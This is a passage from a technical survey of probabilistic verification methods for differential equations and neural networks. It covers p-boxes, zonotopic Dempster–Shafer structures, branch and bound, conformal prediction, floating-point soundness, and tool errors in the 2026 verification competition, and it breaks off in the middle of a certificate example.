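The second test system is the rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x, with both starting values in [0.8, 1.2]. A trajectory fails if it comes within 1.2 of the origin between t = 8 and t = 10. Since the motion preserves the distance from the origin, a trajectory fails exactly if it starts that close, which requires both starting values to be small. Both follow bell-shaped or skewed distributions from the beta family, with a correlation of −0.8, so one is usually large when the other is small. The computed failure probability is at most 0.0000175. This probability is zero at a correlation of −1, and its upper bound rises with the correlation. The lower bound stays at 0 because no box is small enough to lie entirely in the failure set.

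The Duffing oscillator is a driven, damped system with a cubic force. Gray and colleagues used p-boxes for its two starting values and a uniform distribution for the coefficient of the cubic term. They treated this coefficient as a constant third state variable. The system fails if it enters a disc of radius 0.18 at any time up to about t = 52.

The largest system is a quadrotor with 12 state variables that climbs to one metre. It must stay below 1.4 metres, remain above 0.9 metres after the first second, and be within two centimetres of the target after five seconds. Only the initial altitude has a distribution, which is uniform on [−W, W]. The other 11 variables have ranges with no distribution, so the program has to handle just 100 boxes.

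| System | Quantities with a distribution | Intervals for each | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2 | 50 | [0, 0.0000175] | 26 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 3 | 20 | [0, 0.0763] | 125 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 3 | 50 | [0, 0.0339] | 6,576 s |
| Quadrotor, W = 0.4 m | 1 | 100 | [0, 0] | not reported |
| Quadrotor, W = 0.8 m | 1 | 100 | [0.13, 0.25] | not reported |

For the Duffing oscillator, halving the upper bound took about 50 times as long. The benefit of adding probabilities is clearest for the quadrotor with W = 0.8, where a purely set-based analysis would show only that the quadrotor may break its limits. The probability bounds are [0.03, 0.25] for flying too high, [0.13, 0.22] for dropping too low and [0, 0] for missing the final altitude. The upper bound for any failure is also 0.25, so every box that may drop too low may also fly too high. Part of the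 remaining width of the bounds comes from the 11 variables without a distribution, and finer intervals for the altitude would not remove that part.

The Lorenz system is the hardest test, and its published results contain an error. The initial values lie in [0.9, 1.1] for x and [−0.01, 0.01] for y and z, with slightly uncertain uniform distributions. The flowpipe begins to blow up around t = 17.8. Gray and colleagues evaluated it at t = 18.25 with 200 intervals per variable, or eight million boxes, which took 2,023 seconds. They report that y lies between −5.2 and 506.4, with a probability in [0.175, 0.255] of being between 100 and 200 and a probability in [0.105, 0.125] of exceeding 300. They conclude that a verified calculation can still give fairly tight probability bounds for a chaotic system after the bounds on its overall range have become too wide to be useful.

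However, the equations they print do not allow y to reach even 40. Let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)². Differentiating V and inserting the Lorenz equations gives

V′ = 2·(963 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)²), with 963 rounded up from 962.67.

V can therefore grow only where the bracket is positive, and V is less than 1,542 there. Because V starts below 1,447, it never exceeds 1,542, so y always stays between −40 and 40. The true probability that y exceeds 300 is 0, which lies outside the reported interval.

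A belief of 0.105 means that computed sets carrying more than a tenth of the probability lay entirely above 300 and missed the true states. Loose enclosures cannot explain this, because they would raise the plausibility and leave the belief at 0. Either the flowpipe was no longer valid at that time, or the program solved different equations from the printed ones. The results for the other systems may well be correct, but this result should not count as evidence that the method works for chaotic systems.

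### Nested sets instead of a grid

With N intervals for each of d quantities, there are Nᵈ boxes, so a hundred intervals for each of six quantities would mean a trillion boxes. Gray and colleagues therefore propose replacing the grid with a sequence of nested boxes, each containing at least a known share of the probability.

For two quantities, a box can run from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile of each. If they are independent, the box contains 0.8·0.8 = 64% of the probability. For other copulas, the copula volume of the box gives this probability. If the distributions are p-boxes, the program uses the lowest possible 10% quantile and the highest possible 90% quantile, so the box still contains at least as much probability. Evaluating the Taylor models on the box gives a *prediction set*, which contains the state at a later time with at least the same probability. A hundred nested boxes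 need a hundred evaluations, regardless of the number of quantities.

The nested boxes also form a Dempster–Shafer structure, but a cruder one. Suppose the focal elements are [0, 3], [1, 2] and [1.4, 1.6], with masses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The probability of [0.5, 2.5] then lies in [0.75, 1], and that of [−1, 0.5] in [0, 0.25]. With nested sets, either the lower bound (belief) is 0 or the upper bound (plausibility) is 1. If an event contains any of the sets, it also contains the innermost one and therefore overlaps them all, so its plausibility is 1. If it contains none, its belief is 0.

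How tight the probability bounds are depends on the failure set. With x(0) uniform on [−1, 1], the nested sets are the intervals [−s, s], each with probability s. For the failure set [0.9, 1], they give the bounds [0, 0.1], and the true probability is 0.05. For the failure set [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0, 0.5], every nested interval overlaps the failure set and none lies inside it, so the bounds are [0, 1]. The shortcut suits questions about where the state will probably be, or about failures at the edge of its range. Gray and colleagues do not claim that symmetric boxes are the best choice, and they leave the search for better ones to future work.

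They also suggest the less drastic saving of starting with a coarse grid and refining only the boxes that straddle the edge of the failure set. In the example with the uniform distribution, only those boxes contribute to the width of the bounds.

### Dependence that is unknown or only approximately computed

The method assumes that the copula is known exactly. This is a strong assumption, because data too sparse to determine two individual distributions are unlikely to determine how the quantities depend on each other. In the rotation example, the upper bound on the failure probability changes with the correlation, so guessing a correlation of −0.8 could be as misleading as guessing a normal distribution.

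P-box arithmetic can work without assumptions about dependence, and the computation required does not grow exponentially with the number of quantities. But it loses information about dependence during the calculation, even where the dependence was known at the start, and Gray and colleagues expect the bounds to be too wide in many cases. They propose further work on partially known copulas.

Even when the copula C is known, the probability bounds can remain unproven, because the program has to evaluate C at the corners of every box. It can do this rigorously for independence, for the two extreme copulas in two dimensions, and for some families with explicit formulas, such as the Frank and Clayton copulas. Gray and colleagues know of no rigorous algorithm for the Gaussian copula. They use a standard numerical routine that is accurate but partly random, so repeated runs give slightly different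 probability bounds. The rotation and Duffing examples both use a Gaussian copula, so their masses lack guaranteed error bounds, although their flowpipes have them. The figure of 0.0000175 is therefore a very good estimate of an upper bound, not a proven one.

### Probability bounds for learned equations

All these methods start from a known differential equation. *Learning Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems for Formal Uncertainty Propagation and Probabilistic Evaluation* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2026) instead learns the equation from data, in a form that makes probabilities easier to bound. The initial state has a known normal distribution, and the goal is an upper limit on the probability that the state lies in a given box R at time τ.

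The method first replaces every state variable with its quantile in the initial distribution. This turns the state space into a unit cube on which the initial distribution is uniform, so the probability of ending in R is the volume of the set of starting points that lead there. That set may have a complicated shape, but the dynamics carry it to the box R at time τ, so the method starts from R and follows the volume backwards in time without tracking the exact shape.

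A one-dimensional example is u′ = u(1 − u) with R = [0.9, 1] and τ = 0.1. At time τ the set has length 0.1. Its upper end is fixed and its lower end moves up at a speed of 0.9·0.1 = 0.09, so the set shrinks at that rate. A first-order Taylor expansion gives a length of 0.1 + 0.09·0.1 = 0.109 at time 0. Bounding the second derivative of the length by 0.11 limits the remainder to 0.11·0.1²/2 = 0.00055, so the probability is at most 0.10955. The exact value is 0.10937.

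In higher dimensions, each derivative of the volume at time τ is the integral of a known function over the box R. If the learned equation is a polynomial, so is this function, and the program can integrate it exactly. Amorese and Lahijanian use polynomials in the Bernstein basis, whose coefficients also give the bounds needed for the remainder. For longer times, a flowpipe that runs backwards from R bounds the set, and the program starts a new expansion at each step of the flowpipe.

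They tested the method on a van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, and a cart with a swinging pole, which has four. For the oscillator, the bounds were very tight up to τ = 2 and then loosened as the flowpipe widened. For a much smaller region R, the bounds remained informative up to τ = 3. Sampling does worst on rare events like this. 10,000 simulations will most likely not produce an event with a probability of one in a million, whereas the accuracy of the Taylor expansion does not depend on how much probability R contains.

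Amorese and Lahijanian write that methods like the one by Gray and colleagues struggle to guarantee convergence because the sets they compute are always too large. Gray and colleagues argue informally, without a theorem, that their bounds converge as the boxes shrink and the Taylor models improve. Amorese and Lahijanian prove that their bound approaches the true probability, but only as the amount of data, the degree of the learned polynomial and the order of the expansion all grow without limit.

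For a finite amount of data, the bound applies to the learned equation. If the real system differs from that equation, the true probability can exceed the bound, and the method does not limit this difference. The method also needs a lot of memory for larger systems, because the number of polynomial coefficients grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

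## Bounding probabilities at the output of a neural network

For a network on its own, the problem is again to bound the probability of a bad output when we know the inputs only through p-boxes. Bounding a small network's output is fast enough that a program can repeat it for hundreds of thousands of input boxes.

Let x be uniformly distributed on [−1, 1] in the network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), and call an output bad if y > 0.3. This happens when x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the true probability is 0.2. A single zonotope for the whole input range bounds y by [−0.5, 0.75]. Since this interval contains values on both sides of 0.3, it doesn't narrow the probability beyond [0, 1].

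If we now divide the range into four focal elements, each with mass 0.25, every neuron is stable on each element, so a zonotope gives the exact outputs, which are 0 for the two elements below x = 0 and [0, 0.5] for the two above. Two output sets overlap the bad region and none lies inside it, so the probability of a bad output is in [0, 0.5]. With eight focal elements, only [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.75] can lead to a bad output, and the bounds become [0, 0.25]. With sixteen, every x in [0.375, 0.625] gives a bad output, while the adjacent element on each side may give either a good or a bad output, so the bounds are [0.125, 0.25].

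As with differential equations, more focal elements cannot remove all the width of the bounds if the distribution is uncertain. Suppose x is uniform on an interval of length 2 whose centre lies somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Each of these distributions gives a bad output with probability 0.2. But in the p-box that encloses them, F(0.3) can be anything from 0.6 to 0.7 and F(0.7) anything from 0.8 to 0.9, so the best possible bounds from the p-box are [0.1, 0.3]. The extra width comes from the non-uniform distributions that the p-box also contains.

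### Zonotopes as focal elements

*Probabilistic verification of neural networks* (Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda) describes a method for several inputs. The method divides the inputs into boxes with masses, like the grid method for differential equations, but assumes the inputs are independent. It then turns each box into a zonotope, passes it through the network with the usual ReLU relaxation, and computes the belief and plausibility of a bad output from the output zonotopes.

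The list of zonotopes with their masses is a *zonotopic Dempster–Shafer structure*. This method computes new relaxations for each box, whereas the method for differential equations reused a single flowpipe. On small boxes most neurons are stable, so the relaxation errors shrink as the grid gets finer.

Two simpler methods lack this advantage. One gives every neuron its own list of intervals with masses. The other, the *probabilistic zonotope*, passes a single zonotope for the whole input set through the network and only then uses the distributions of its symbols. (Kousik calls this a probabilistic affine form and uses "probabilistic zonotope" for a set of normal distributions whose means fill a zonotope.)

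Goubault and colleagues compare the three on a network with inputs x₁ uniform on [−2, 2] and x₂ uniform on [−1, 1]. The hidden neurons are a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the outputs are y₁ = a₁ − a₂ and y₂ = a₁ + a₂. The true probability is 0 for y₁ ≤ −2 and 0.25 for y₂ ≥ 2.

| Focal elements per input | Event | Intervals | Probabilistic zonotope | Zonotopic structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
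| 10 | y₁ ≤ −2 | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.03] |
| 10 | y₂ ≥ 2 | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| 1,000 | y₁ ≤ −2 | [0, 0.063] | [0, 0.251] | [0, 0.000003] |
| 1,000 | y₂ ≥ 2 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0, 0.751] | [0.25, 0.251] |

Only the zonotopic structure approaches the true values. The interval lists do not record that a₁ and a₂ depend on the same inputs, so the program must allow for any dependence between them. For the probabilistic zonotope, we can calculate the limit by hand. With x₁ = 2ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, the ReLU relaxation gives y₁ = −ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.75ε₄. The distribution of the error symbols ε₃ and ε₄ is unknown, so they may lower y₁ by 1.5 at any value of ε₂. The program therefore has to count every case with ε₂ ≥ 0.5 as a possible violation. These cases have a probability of 0.25, however finely the program divides the inputs.

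### ProbStars

The closest alternative is the *ProbStar*, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is a star set whose variables follow a normal distribution truncated at the boundary of the predicate. The method can split the star exactly at an unstable ReLU neuron. After the last layer, it adds the condition for an unsafe output to each piece and computes the probability of the part that satisfies it.

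In the one-input example, suppose x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ⅓, truncated to [−1, 1]. The exact pieces are [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. The condition y > 0.3 removes the first piece and leaves the values of x from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the third, with a total probability of 0.167.

Goubault and colleagues ran their method on the ProbStar benchmarks, using independent normal input distributions truncated to the input box. For ACAS Xu, the bad event is that "clear of conflict" gets the highest score, which makes it the least recommended advisory. The rocket lander's control network has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the bad event is a command that fails to stop the rocket from tilting further.

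| Network | Zonotopic structure | ProbStars, approximate | ProbStars, exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-6 | [0, 0.020], 46 s | [0.000003, 0.053], 207 s | 0.000019, 1,424 s |
| ACAS Xu 2-2 | [0.004, 0.081], 48 s | [0.020, 0.094], 299 s | 0.035, 2,103 s |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | [0.00006, 0.136], 44 s | [0.002, 0.075], 331 s | 0.004, 2,598 s |
| Rocket lander 0 | [0, 0.034], 78 s | [0.000000004, 0.067], 1,159 s | 0.00000008, 5,904 s |

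The ProbStar times come from its developers, who used a slightly faster computer and up to eight processor cores, so the table probably understates the zonotopic method's advantage in speed. Its bounds are about as tight as those of the approximate ProbStars, but both methods give loose bounds for rare events. On ACAS Xu 1-6, the zonotopic method proves only that the probability is at most 2%, about a thousand times the estimate in the last column.

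That estimate is a numerical approximation, not a proven bound. The sets are exact, but a polytope with slanted sides in five dimensions has no simple formula for its probability under a normal distribution. When Goubault and Putot repeated the exact analysis of ACAS Xu 1-6 on one, four and eight cores, they got 0.0000072, 0.0000068 and 0.0000156 instead of 0.0000187. On ACAS Xu 1-7, which is tested against a different property, the approximate ProbStars gave [0.9801, 0.9804] and the exact sets gave 0.9769, so at least one result must be wrong. The network satisfies this property on the whole input box, and the zonotopic method returned [1, 1] in a quarter of a second.

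The zonotopic method still depends on a good grid. For the first three rows of the table, Goubault and colleagues manually split the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 boxes. They also tried an automatic rule that starts with one interval per input and refines the inputs that affect the result most. On ACAS Xu 1-6, this rule reached [0, 0.028] in 112 seconds with almost the same grid as the manual one.

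### Dependent inputs and imprecise copulas

Independence is often the least credible assumption. An aircraft's speed and its distance from another aircraft, for example, may well be related. Goubault and colleagues therefore also built a version for inputs with a known copula. This version uses interval lists again, but stores the dependence between neurons as copula values on a grid. On the two-input network, with 100 focal elements per input, it bounded the probability of y₂ ≥ 2 by [0.23, 0.27]. The plain interval lists gave [0.05, 0.52] and the zonotopic structure [0.25, 0.26]. But with normally distributed inputs and only ten focal elements, the bounds were [0, 0.98], far wider than the [0, 0.27] from plain lists.

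This version also handles smooth activations. Goubault and colleagues applied it to networks with up to eight sigmoid layers, trained to imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. They bounded how often the networks output advice to brake.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) drops the requirement that the copula be known exactly. It uses an *imprecise copula*, a pair of functions that bound the unknown copula from below and above. It also uses *interval belief structures*, in which each focal element has a range of possible masses instead of a single mass. Because the masses must add up to 1, each range can restrict the others. If three focal elements have masses in [0.1, 0.9], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.3], the first mass must lie in [0.3, 0.5].

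The mass of a box is again a sum of copula values at its corners, each added or subtracted. For an upper bound, the method uses the upper function at the added corners and the lower function at the subtracted ones. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. This is sound, but it treats the corner values as if they could vary independently, which brings back the dependency problem. For example, if nothing is known about the dependence between two quantities, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.75 for the box between the 25% and 50% quantiles of each, although that box can never hold more than 0.25. Narrower limits on the copula reduce this effect.

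At an affine layer, the method adds the intervals in every combination of the inputs' focal elements and gives each sum the mass range of its combination. It also records which input box each sum came from. Two neurons that receive the same input are strongly dependent even if the original inputs were not. The method uses its records to compute a new imprecise copula that includes this dependence.

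ReLU creates a different problem because it sends all negative values to 0. Part of the probability collects at that point, below which the copula is no longer unique. The method therefore merges all focal elements that start at or below 0 into one. In the example with x uniform on [−1, 1] and four focal elements, ReLU(x) keeps only two, [0, 0.5] with mass 0.75 and [0.5, 1] with mass 0.25. The true output is 0 with probability 0.5, but the merged structure no longer shows this. One-to-one activations, such as sigmoid, need no merging.

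The number of combinations grows exponentially. With ten focal elements for each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, every neuron in the first layer gets up to 100,000 focal elements. The second layer would then have to combine the focal elements of 50 neurons, which gives up to 10²⁵⁰ combinations. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues had not implemented the method when they published it, and they expect it may need further rules for merging focal elements. It is therefore unknown how tight the bounds would be on a realistic network.

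### Branch and bound over probabilities

Most boxes in a fixed grid cover inputs that a coarser grid would already have settled. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, instead choose the boxes during the calculation. The program starts with a single box and the bounds [0, 1] on the probability of a bad output. It takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bounds the network's output on each with CROWN. If all outputs from a box are bad, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If none are bad, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. Otherwise it splits the box.

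In the example with y > 0.3, the first split rules out the half with x ≤ 0 and lowers the upper bound to 0.5. After examining 13 boxes, the bounds are [0.125, 0.25], the same as with 16 equal focal elements. Examining four more boxes tightens the bounds to [0.1875, 0.25], which would take 32 boxes on a uniform grid. From then on, each round examines only the four halves of the two boxes that contain the edges of the bad region, x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, whereas a uniform grid doubles its number of boxes. The advantage is smaller with more inputs because the edge of the bad region is then a surface that passes through many boxes.

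The program can also verify statements that combine several probabilities. For example, a fairness test called *demographic parity* requires a hiring network's acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of its rate for the advantaged group. If the program has bounded these rates by [0.30, 0.32] and [0.34, 0.36], respectively, their ratio is at least 0.30/0.36, or 0.83. The network therefore passes the test, and the program can stop.

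Boetius and colleagues tested the program on a desktop computer without a graphics processor:

- On a benchmark of small fairness problems, it took a median of 4 seconds. FairSquare, an older verifier, took 44 seconds on the problems that both could solve. The new program also solved four more within 15 minutes.
- On robustness probabilities for ACAS Xu, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with a published average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, whose developers used a faster computer.
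- On a new benchmark about fairness in predicting income, with one to eight inputs, it solved seven of eight problems within an hour.

The networks in the older fairness benchmark have only one or two hidden neurons, so the ACAS Xu result is more informative. Goubault and colleagues also used ACAS Xu, but with different input distributions, so the two methods' running times are not comparable.

Branch and bound requires a single, exactly known input distribution and a formula for the probability of any box. This works for independent inputs and for many *Bayesian networks*, which build a joint distribution from simple conditional ones. A correlated normal input vector z can be written as z = Ax + μ, where A is a matrix, μ is the mean of z, and x is a vector of independent standard normal variables. Boetius and colleagues put this affine map in front of the network and split the range of x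 instead of z. The program then never has to compute the probability of a box under a correlated normal distribution, the step that lacked a rigorous algorithm in the method for differential equations.

The bounds are sound whenever the program stops, except for rounding errors in the probabilities, which the program does not yet control. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the program eventually reaches an answer, provided the statement is not exactly at its limit and the network's output has zero probability of being exactly on the edge of the bad set. The proof does not cover the splitting rule that was fastest in their tests, but it covers a variant with similar speed. No method can be fast in every case, because computing the probability exactly is #P-hard even for uniform inputs, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

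For images, dividing the input space into boxes is impractical, and the input distribution can't be written down. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) learns the distribution with a *flow model*, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into realistic data. The network is designed to map a simple set with flat sides onto the most typical inputs, which together have a probability of, say, 99%. An ordinary verifier can then check a property for all of these inputs at once. If the proof succeeds, the probability of a violation is at most 1% under the learned distribution. In a test of whether a digit classifier is always confident about the digits 0 and 9, an unrestricted verifier returned counterexamples that looked like noise, while a verifier restricted to the typical inputs returned typical ones. The 1% bound applies to real images only as far as the flow model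 describes their distribution correctly.

### Guarantees that rest on samples

Sampling avoids the exponential growth but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose we draw 44 random inputs from a box and none of them gives a bad output. If more than 10% of the box were bad, this would happen with probability less than 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. For any network, we can then say with 99% confidence that at most 10% of the box is bad. Unlike a verified bound, this statement may be false if the sample was unlucky.

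*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gave an early guarantee of this statistical kind. Its tool, NPAQ, estimates how many inputs to a network with binary weights have a given property, within an error bound that the user chooses. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) presents ε-ProVe, which uses statistical bounds on the outputs to find regions of the input space where a network is safe. ε-ProVe is designed to underestimate the safe area, but its estimate is a true lower bound only with a stated probability.

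*Conformal prediction* bounds how far a network's prediction may be from the truth, which no analysis of the network alone can do. One can run a trained network on 99 new examples with known answers and sort the prediction errors by size. For the next input, one can then predict the range of values that differ from the network's output by at most the 90th smallest error. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the true answer lies in the range with a probability of at least 90%.

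The guarantee holds for any network and any shape of distribution, provided the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If the sensor ages or the customers change, the guarantee no longer applies. A p-box can allow for such changes only if someone anticipated them. The 90% is an average over inputs and over possible sets of 99 examples. For a kind of input that makes up 5% of cases, the range could miss the true value every time. For a particular set of 99 examples, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

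Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, combine conformal prediction with zonotopes. A *surrogate model* is a network that imitates a slow simulation, for example of a plasma, and outputs a whole field of values at once. Separate ranges for thousands of grid points would ignore that neighbouring errors are related. Gray and colleagues instead compress the errors into a few coordinates, enclose them in a zonotope with centre c and generators G, and choose a point p where the errors are densest. They then shrink the zonotope towards p:

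centre (1 − s)c + sp, generators (1 − s)G, for s from 0 to 1.

In one dimension, with c = 1, G = 2 and p = 0, the full set is [−1, 3], and s = 0.5 gives [−0.5, 1.5]. Conformal prediction determines how far the zonotope can shrink while keeping the required coverage. An exact linear map then takes the shrunken zonotope back to the full field. The resulting set is guaranteed to contain all values of the true field simultaneously with at least the chosen probability.

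The compression discards part of every error, so Gray and colleagues add a box that encloses the discarded parts of the known errors. The next error could still fall outside this box, so the calibration must also account for that possibility.

The nested zonotopes form a Dempster–Shafer structure, as the nested boxes do for differential equations, and their probabilities carry over to later quantities in the same way. A verified method can therefore propagate a statistical guarantee through further calculations without weakening it.

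*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck et al., 2025) places the uncertainty inside the network, as unknown quantities that range over a zonotope. The same internal uncertainty can affect the output more for some inputs than for others, so the prediction sets vary in size and shape. A single linear program makes the zonotope just large enough for the prediction sets to contain all the known answers, except any that the user removes as outliers. Many other methods instead need one data set to choose the shape of the sets and another to calibrate them.

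Their guarantee comes from *scenario theory*, which assumes independent samples and extends the argument with 44 inputs. If the linear program set only one size, and 44 known answers all lay in the sets, then with 99% confidence at least 90% of future answers would too. More adjustable sizes require more data. This guarantee applies to the specific predictor the user has built, while the standard conformal guarantee averages over many possible predictors. In experiments by Lützow and colleagues, the zonotopes were smaller than the sets from standard conformal methods and covered a similar share of the test data.

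## Errors in verifiers and how their results are checked

A verifier can wrongly report that a property holds because it rounded a bound in the wrong direction or because its code contains a bug. Its proof can also be correct but apply to a different network, equation or condition from the one in use. Outward rounding prevents only the rounding errors.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Solvers for differential equations usually round every bound outwards, because a rounding error in one step becomes part of the starting set of the next. In a chaotic system such as Lorenz's, that error grows exponentially. If the starting point is exact, as in Robertson's chemical reaction, rounding contributes to the error the solver is supposed to bound. Outward rounding is also practical for these solvers because their time steps run one after another on an ordinary processor, which can switch its rounding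 direction.

Most network verifiers for graphics processors compute in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They spend much of their time multiplying large matrices, using fast library routines that round to the nearest representable number and cannot be set to round up or down. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so rounding changes the result of each operation by at most 6 parts in 100 million. For a neuron that adds up 3,072 products, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, the total error is at most about 0.02% of the sum of the products' absolute values.

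Relaxation errors are usually much larger than rounding errors and always widen the bounds, so a bound normally remains correct despite rounding. This is less certain with branch and bound, because no relaxation error remains once it has split every unstable neuron. It also discards a subproblem as soon as the bound proves the condition, however narrowly, so among millions of subproblems, some may pass by less than the rounding error. Mixed-integer solvers add another small error because they accept solutions that violate a constraint within a tolerance.

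PyRAT has a stricter mode that rounds every operation outwards. Lemesle and colleagues explain that this mode works only on the CPU and that users can turn it off to save time. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, and anything it computed on the GPU was not rounded outwards.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even perfect outward rounding only guarantees bounds on the output that a network would have in exact arithmetic. The device that runs the network also rounds, and its result depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change between runs.

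Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier bounds the exact output, and a *practically sound* one bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that the first does not imply the second, even for a plain sum of fixed numbers. Adding the numbers in one order may require no rounding, so interval arithmetic returns a single number. Adding them in another order may require rounding and give a slightly different result, which falls outside that interval. For such sums, CROWN and zonotopes reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it, so they have the same problem. Verifying in higher precision does not help, because it only makes the bounds on the exact output more accurate.

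To show that this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the operations. Each of the eight verifiers they tested certified some of these networks as robust, although the networks lose that robustness in certain environments. Because the networks were deliberately malicious, the experiment gives little evidence of how often an honestly trained network would fail in this way. It matters most to people who rely on a verifier to find hidden behaviour in a network from an untrusted source. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) concludes from earlier work that numerical differences between implementations can invalidate many safety proofs even without an attacker.

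One remedy is to keep the computing environment constant. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the device always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. *TAO* (2025) mentions systems that make network computations exactly reproducible, but they are considerably slower and take considerable engineering work. Another is to verify the code that runs the network, usually written in C, instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not contain enough detail for this.

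A verifier can also widen its bounds enough to cover every order of summation. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact lowest and highest sums over all orders is NP-hard, and show that sorting the numbers by size does not always find them. But a looser bound is easy to compute. Whatever the order, a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic differs from the exact sum by at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, provided no number is too small for the format. The verifier can widen the bounds on every neuron's input by this amount, or add it to a zonotope as another generator. If a network's behaviour depends heavily on rounding, the extra term is large and the verifier returns "unknown". The formula does not cover fast convolution methods that replace the sum with a different calculation.

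### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Bugs are easier to count than rounding errors, because the annual competition compares the answers of many tools. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels 15 correct ones. The table shows the eight tools for which Ladner and colleagues list answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample.

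| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

Some of the listed answers are faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that made counterexamples invalid when the tool wrote them out. A user who ran the network on such a counterexample would notice the mistake immediately. For NeuralSAT and nnenum, the listed answers make up 3% to 4% of all their answers, but the published totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

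The counts can also miss errors, because a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, and no tool finds one on the hardest instances. SobolBox, for example, samples the network, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports a proof if no output it has found violates the condition. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition accepted 204 of them as proofs. NNV and n2v also use conformal prediction for some large networks, which gives only a statistical guarantee.

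Rounding makes counterexamples harder to check as well. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that were valid to within a small tolerance, but this can admit counterexamples to a condition that holds. Suppose a network computes y = x for x in [0, 1], and the condition is y ≤ 1. The condition holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the condition while another refuted it, and both results would be correct under the rules.

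Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check the output. If the output misses the unsafe set by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also a rounded calculation, so borderline cases are still decided by convention.

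### Tests with known answers

A benchmark with known answers can expose false proofs even when no tool finds a counterexample. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks encode logical formulas, Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. Only the networks for satisfiable formulas have a counterexample, so the correct answer is known for every instance. The organisers are considering using such answers in future scoring.

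*SoundnessBench* (2024) plants known counterexamples in networks that look more like ordinary classifiers. The networks are trained to give wrong answers on certain inputs chosen in advance, but correct and robust answers on most other inputs. Gradient-based attacks rarely find the planted counterexamples, so the verifier has to start its proof search. Testing verifiers on 206 planted counterexamples revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known tools.

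The version the α,β-CROWN team proposed for the 2026 competition has 60 instances, and only some contain a planted counterexample. If all did, developers would know the right answer without running their tool.

Such tests, like running a network on sample inputs, can reveal errors but can't show that there are none. A verifier may pass all of them and still give a false proof for the network an engineer needs to verify.

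### Certificates for branch and bound

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. A branch-and-bound proof is harder to check because it may consist of millions of closed cases, and the user normally sees only the final answer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to also produce a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

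The certificate is a tree that matches the search. Every inner node records a split, and every leaf records why its case is impossible. Take the two-neuron network, y = a₁ − 2a₂ with a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and suppose a verifier has to show that no x in [−1, 1] gives y ≥ 0.6. Splitting on the first neuron, and then on the second where the first is active, gives three leaves:

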